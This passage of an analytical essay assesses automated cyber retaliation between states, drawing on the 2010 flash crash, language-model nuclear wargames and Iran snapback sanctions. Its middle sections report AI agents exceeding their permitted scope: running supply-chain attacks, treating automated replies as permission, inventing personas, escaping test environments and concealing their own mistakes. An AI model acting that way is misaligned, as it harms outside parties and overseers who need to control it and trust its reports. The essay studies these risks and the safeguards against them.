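If only one state is bound to respond, the other's leaders can end the exchange by not answering. If both are bound, it usually continues until a system fails. Each government might therefore think the extra danger was modest if it considered only its own system. If both also had monitors that produced a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of weeks, as in the earlier example, the yearly chance of at least one false alarm would rise from 23 per cent with one state's monitor to 41 per cent with both.

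A could prevent a chain of automatic retaliation by making its system respond only to forbidden AI research and leaving its leaders to decide how to answer any retaliation from B. B would then know that it could retaliate once without triggering an automatic reply, which would make A's original threat less frightening.

### The stock-market crash of May 2010

Financial markets provide the best-documented case of automatic systems driving each other to extremes. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the sequence of events in a joint report that September.

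An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Computers at high-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Because the program's designers had tied its sales to volume, this trading made it sell faster, as instructed, although few new buyers had appeared.

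An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures price began to rise. But the pause did not cover individual shares, many of which were still falling. Some traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from earlier levels.

From June 2010, American exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Regulators later replaced these pauses with moving price limits. A pause can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. Investors rushed to sell before they were locked in. The rule closed the market early twice in four days, and the authorities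 abandoned it.

A pause between two automated cyber forces could similarly give people time to find out what had happened. It would have to cover every kind of attack, since a truce in cyberspace would not stop drone attacks. Two hostile states also have no exchange above them that could stop both systems at once or undo the damage afterwards. If each side knew when a pause was coming, it might rush to attack before the pause began.

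### Machines that can read an apology

A language model could in principle read the rival leader's message and decide whether to stop, which a fixed rule cannot do. But research on military automation has long given reasons to doubt that this would calm a crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, described a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also varied their systems' autonomy to show their resolve. The report judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals to de-escalate. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), discusses the related fear of "flash wars", named after the stock market "flash crash".

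The 2020 game predates modern language models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, and the models chose it only 6.9 per cent of the time. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be as little as an alert, the other reduced its level of force a quarter of the time.

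Payne also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one and telling only the side responsible. GPT-5.2 twice chose to stop short of full nuclear war, but an accident escalated its action to that level. After accidents in other games, some models planned to take advantage of seeming reckless instead of trying to correct that impression. A system may therefore not disclose a mistake even when it knows it has made one.

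Payne's claim that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict matters for binding. Two copies of Claude that mostly believed each other's threats reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from one game. The outcomes seem to have differed because the copies of Claude expected each other to attack, while the copies of GPT-5.2 expected restraint. An automatic attack system would create the same expectation of attack.

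*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English. Developers have since released newer models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result. The two analysts, from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, even in a second version in which Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, which instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

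League and Dawson suspect that the instruction mattered more than any built-in aggression. They cannot be sure, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. If they are right, this is a problem for automated sabotage, because a system built to stop a rival's project has an aggressive objective. In their games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. A language model in charge of a response might likewise follow a familiar pattern and overlook an offer that should have changed its course.

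### Responses that spread beyond the target

A state that automated its cyber response would probably use AI agents, since a script written months earlier may fail against a network that has changed. The agents in AISI's hardened network were given only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it. This flexibility makes them more likely to succeed, but it also prevents their owner from knowing beforehand what they will attack.

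In other simulations, AISI gave agents a security test with a limited set of targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went outside those limits and completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install. The figure was 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When AISI made the limits explicit in the instructions, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on outside targets.

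GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. The effect of requiring agents to ask before attacking therefore depends on how their requests are answered. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Military users would probably remove those safeguards too, because the safeguards would stop them from attacking anybody.

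The main danger of a supply-chain attack is that it reaches everyone who uses the software. In 2017 Russian military hackers hid malicious code, later called NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and American officials estimated the damage at about $10 billion. AI developers in rival countries use many of the same free software tools. An attack on a Chinese laboratory through one of these tools could disable projects in Europe or in the attacker's own country, and countries that had no part in the dispute might retaliate.

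### Attacks that nobody ordered

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AISI's own agents attacked real people in July 2026. The agents took 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to argue for the code and used an anonymity network. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no lasting harm.

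AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters, and some instructions wrongly implied that the task could not be solved by permitted means. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the unauthorized behaviour had begun three days earlier. A quick way to stop agents is of little use if nobody is watching them. Because AISI is part of the British government, a foreign laboratory that traced such an attack to AISI's computers could reasonably have concluded that Britain had ordered it.

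The same month, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during its own tests, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet.

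No government had ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and the company disclosed it before OpenAI confirmed where the agents had come from. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory protected by an automatic response, China might have retaliated against the United States before OpenAI could explain. Help Net Security reported that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had also broken into a government website for public health statistics and opened files that were not public. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an American attack, but a rival might have suspected one.

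Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, tested how officials might handle such a case. They ran the same exercise four times for RAND, with current and former officials and policy analysts playing the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, investigators traced it to AI agents that had escaped all control.

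The players wanted different responses depending on who was responsible. They would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against uncontrolled AI agents, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They saw that a forceful move against China would rule out the cooperation they might need a week later. Yet because they feared further attacks, they favoured more aggressive action before they knew who was responsible.

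Smith and colleagues recorded discussions rather than counting decisions, so their findings cannot show how often real officials would blame the wrong party. The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences for military communications and cutting off data centres that might be infected. A state can automate these steps with much less risk, because a mistake mostly harms its own operations.

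### What the safeguards cost

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes limits for autonomous weapons that would also suit automated sabotage. A separate mechanism that the AI cannot influence would decide whether the AI may act. The system would wait a fixed time before any grave step and abort unless it received authorization. It could act alone only where the stakes were low and the effects reversible. He also warns against checking each step in isolation, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious damage.

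Oktenli focuses on keeping commanders in control and does not consider how such limits would affect deterrence. Most of these limits make the threat less certain.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Automating only reversible steps | Lasting damage from a mistake | Only the mild part of the threat is certain |
| A delay before acting | Attacks that new information would have stopped | Leaders have time to cancel |
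| An expiry date | Orders that outlast their purpose | Leaders can let the order lapse |
| Default to inaction | Attacks when communications fail | The rival can stop the response by cutting the link |
| Direct communication | Misunderstanding of what has happened and why | The rival can stall, and may infer that leaders are able to stop |
| Human decision for strikes | A war started by a machine | The harshest threats remain as doubtful as before |

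**Reversible steps** might include blocking a data centre's network connection or locking its files with a key that the attacker can hand over later. The victim must believe the attacker has undone everything, which is difficult if it suspects hidden code. Such steps are also weak threats. In the earlier deterrence model, suppose a reversible attack causes the rival a loss of 10 and has a one-in-four chance of stopping a project worth 90. The required chance of detection and response is then 90 / (0.25 × 90 + 10), or about 2.8, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. A reversible attack would deter only as a warning that something worse might follow.

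A delay weakens the threat less than one might expect if leaders tend to let the system run. The rival expects the hesitant leader described earlier to order an attack only 40 per cent of the time. If he cancelled in half of the cases where he was unwilling to attack, a machine that always gave him two days to cancel would still attack with a probability of about 0.69, just above the 0.67 needed for the threat to work. If he cancelled in three-quarters of those cases, the probability would fall to 0.54 and the threat would fail.

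**An expiry date** makes leaders reconsider old triggers, which nobody did for years with the American nuclear instructions of the 1960s. But if an order had a 90 per cent chance of being renewed each month, it would have only a 53 per cent chance of surviving six renewals, so a rival might wait for it to lapse. A deadline can also encourage drastic action. Half of Payne's games with a time limit ended within two turns of it, some after a losing side had turned to nuclear weapons. Those games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not have been the only cause.

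**A default to inaction** means that the system does not act if it loses contact with the leadership. Perimeter did the opposite and passed on launch authority when contact was lost. That made sense for retaliation after a nuclear attack, but when the threat is sabotage in peacetime, a broken link is more likely to mean a technical fault than a war. However, a rival that knew about the default would have a reason to attack the communications system first, and the system's owner might mistake this for the start of a larger attack.

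**Direct communication** probably has the fewest drawbacks. The players in RAND's exercise wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis, so that both governments would already be familiar with the danger of uncontrolled agents. An attacker could use the same channel to explain what its system was doing and what would make it stop, which would make the threat both clearer and safer. However, an explanation from the rival is useful only if someone on the attacker's side can act on it.

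**Requiring a human decision for strikes** leaves only the lowest-level responses automatic. The president would still have to approve a missile attack on a data centre, and rivals could still doubt that he would. A rival that could survive the automated sabotage would then face much the same uncertain threat that binding the state in advance was meant to replace.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

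The United Nations sanctions on Iran that returned in September 2025 are the closest real example of an automatic response to a feared weapons project, though they involved no violence. The Security Council had lifted them under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and its Resolution 2231 set out the "snapback" procedure for restoring them. If any government in the agreement complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted.

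This reversed the usual effect of a veto. Normally Russia or China can block sanctions on a friendly country by voting against them. Here, any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution that would have prevented their return. People started the process, but after that the sanctions would return without further action.

Britain, France and Germany made the complaint on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September, Iran and the UN's nuclear inspectors agreed on how to resume inspections, but the three governments did not think Iran had done enough. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes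 a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Snapback therefore worked as its designers had promised, despite the objections of two permanent members. It also had several of the safeguards described above. The delay gave Iran time to make an offer, the Council could have accepted one, and governments could lift the sanctions again. The power to restore sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025. This deadline made the threat more believable in its last months, because the three governments would lose the power if they didn't use it by then. The deadline may also have led them to act when they would otherwise have kept talking.

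The threat did not stop Iran's nuclear work. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent purity, close to weapons grade, in 2021, after the United States had left the agreement. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of this material, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, before anyone had used snapback. After the sanctions returned, Iran abandoned the September arrangement with the inspectors. The sanctions came back automatically, but their enforcement still depended on each government's willingness to apply them, and Russia and China said they had no legal force.

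Governments also have to agree that the response was validly triggered. The Trump administration tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the Iran nuclear deal. Nearly all the other Security Council members said it no longer had the right to do so, and they disregarded the attempt.

An AI agreement could copy the procedure by making licences for advanced chips lapse thirty days after a complaint unless the members voted to continue them. A mistaken complaint would cost money but kill nobody, and the members could restore the licences later. The threat would work only against a country that still needed foreign chips, and that country could keep running the chips it already had.
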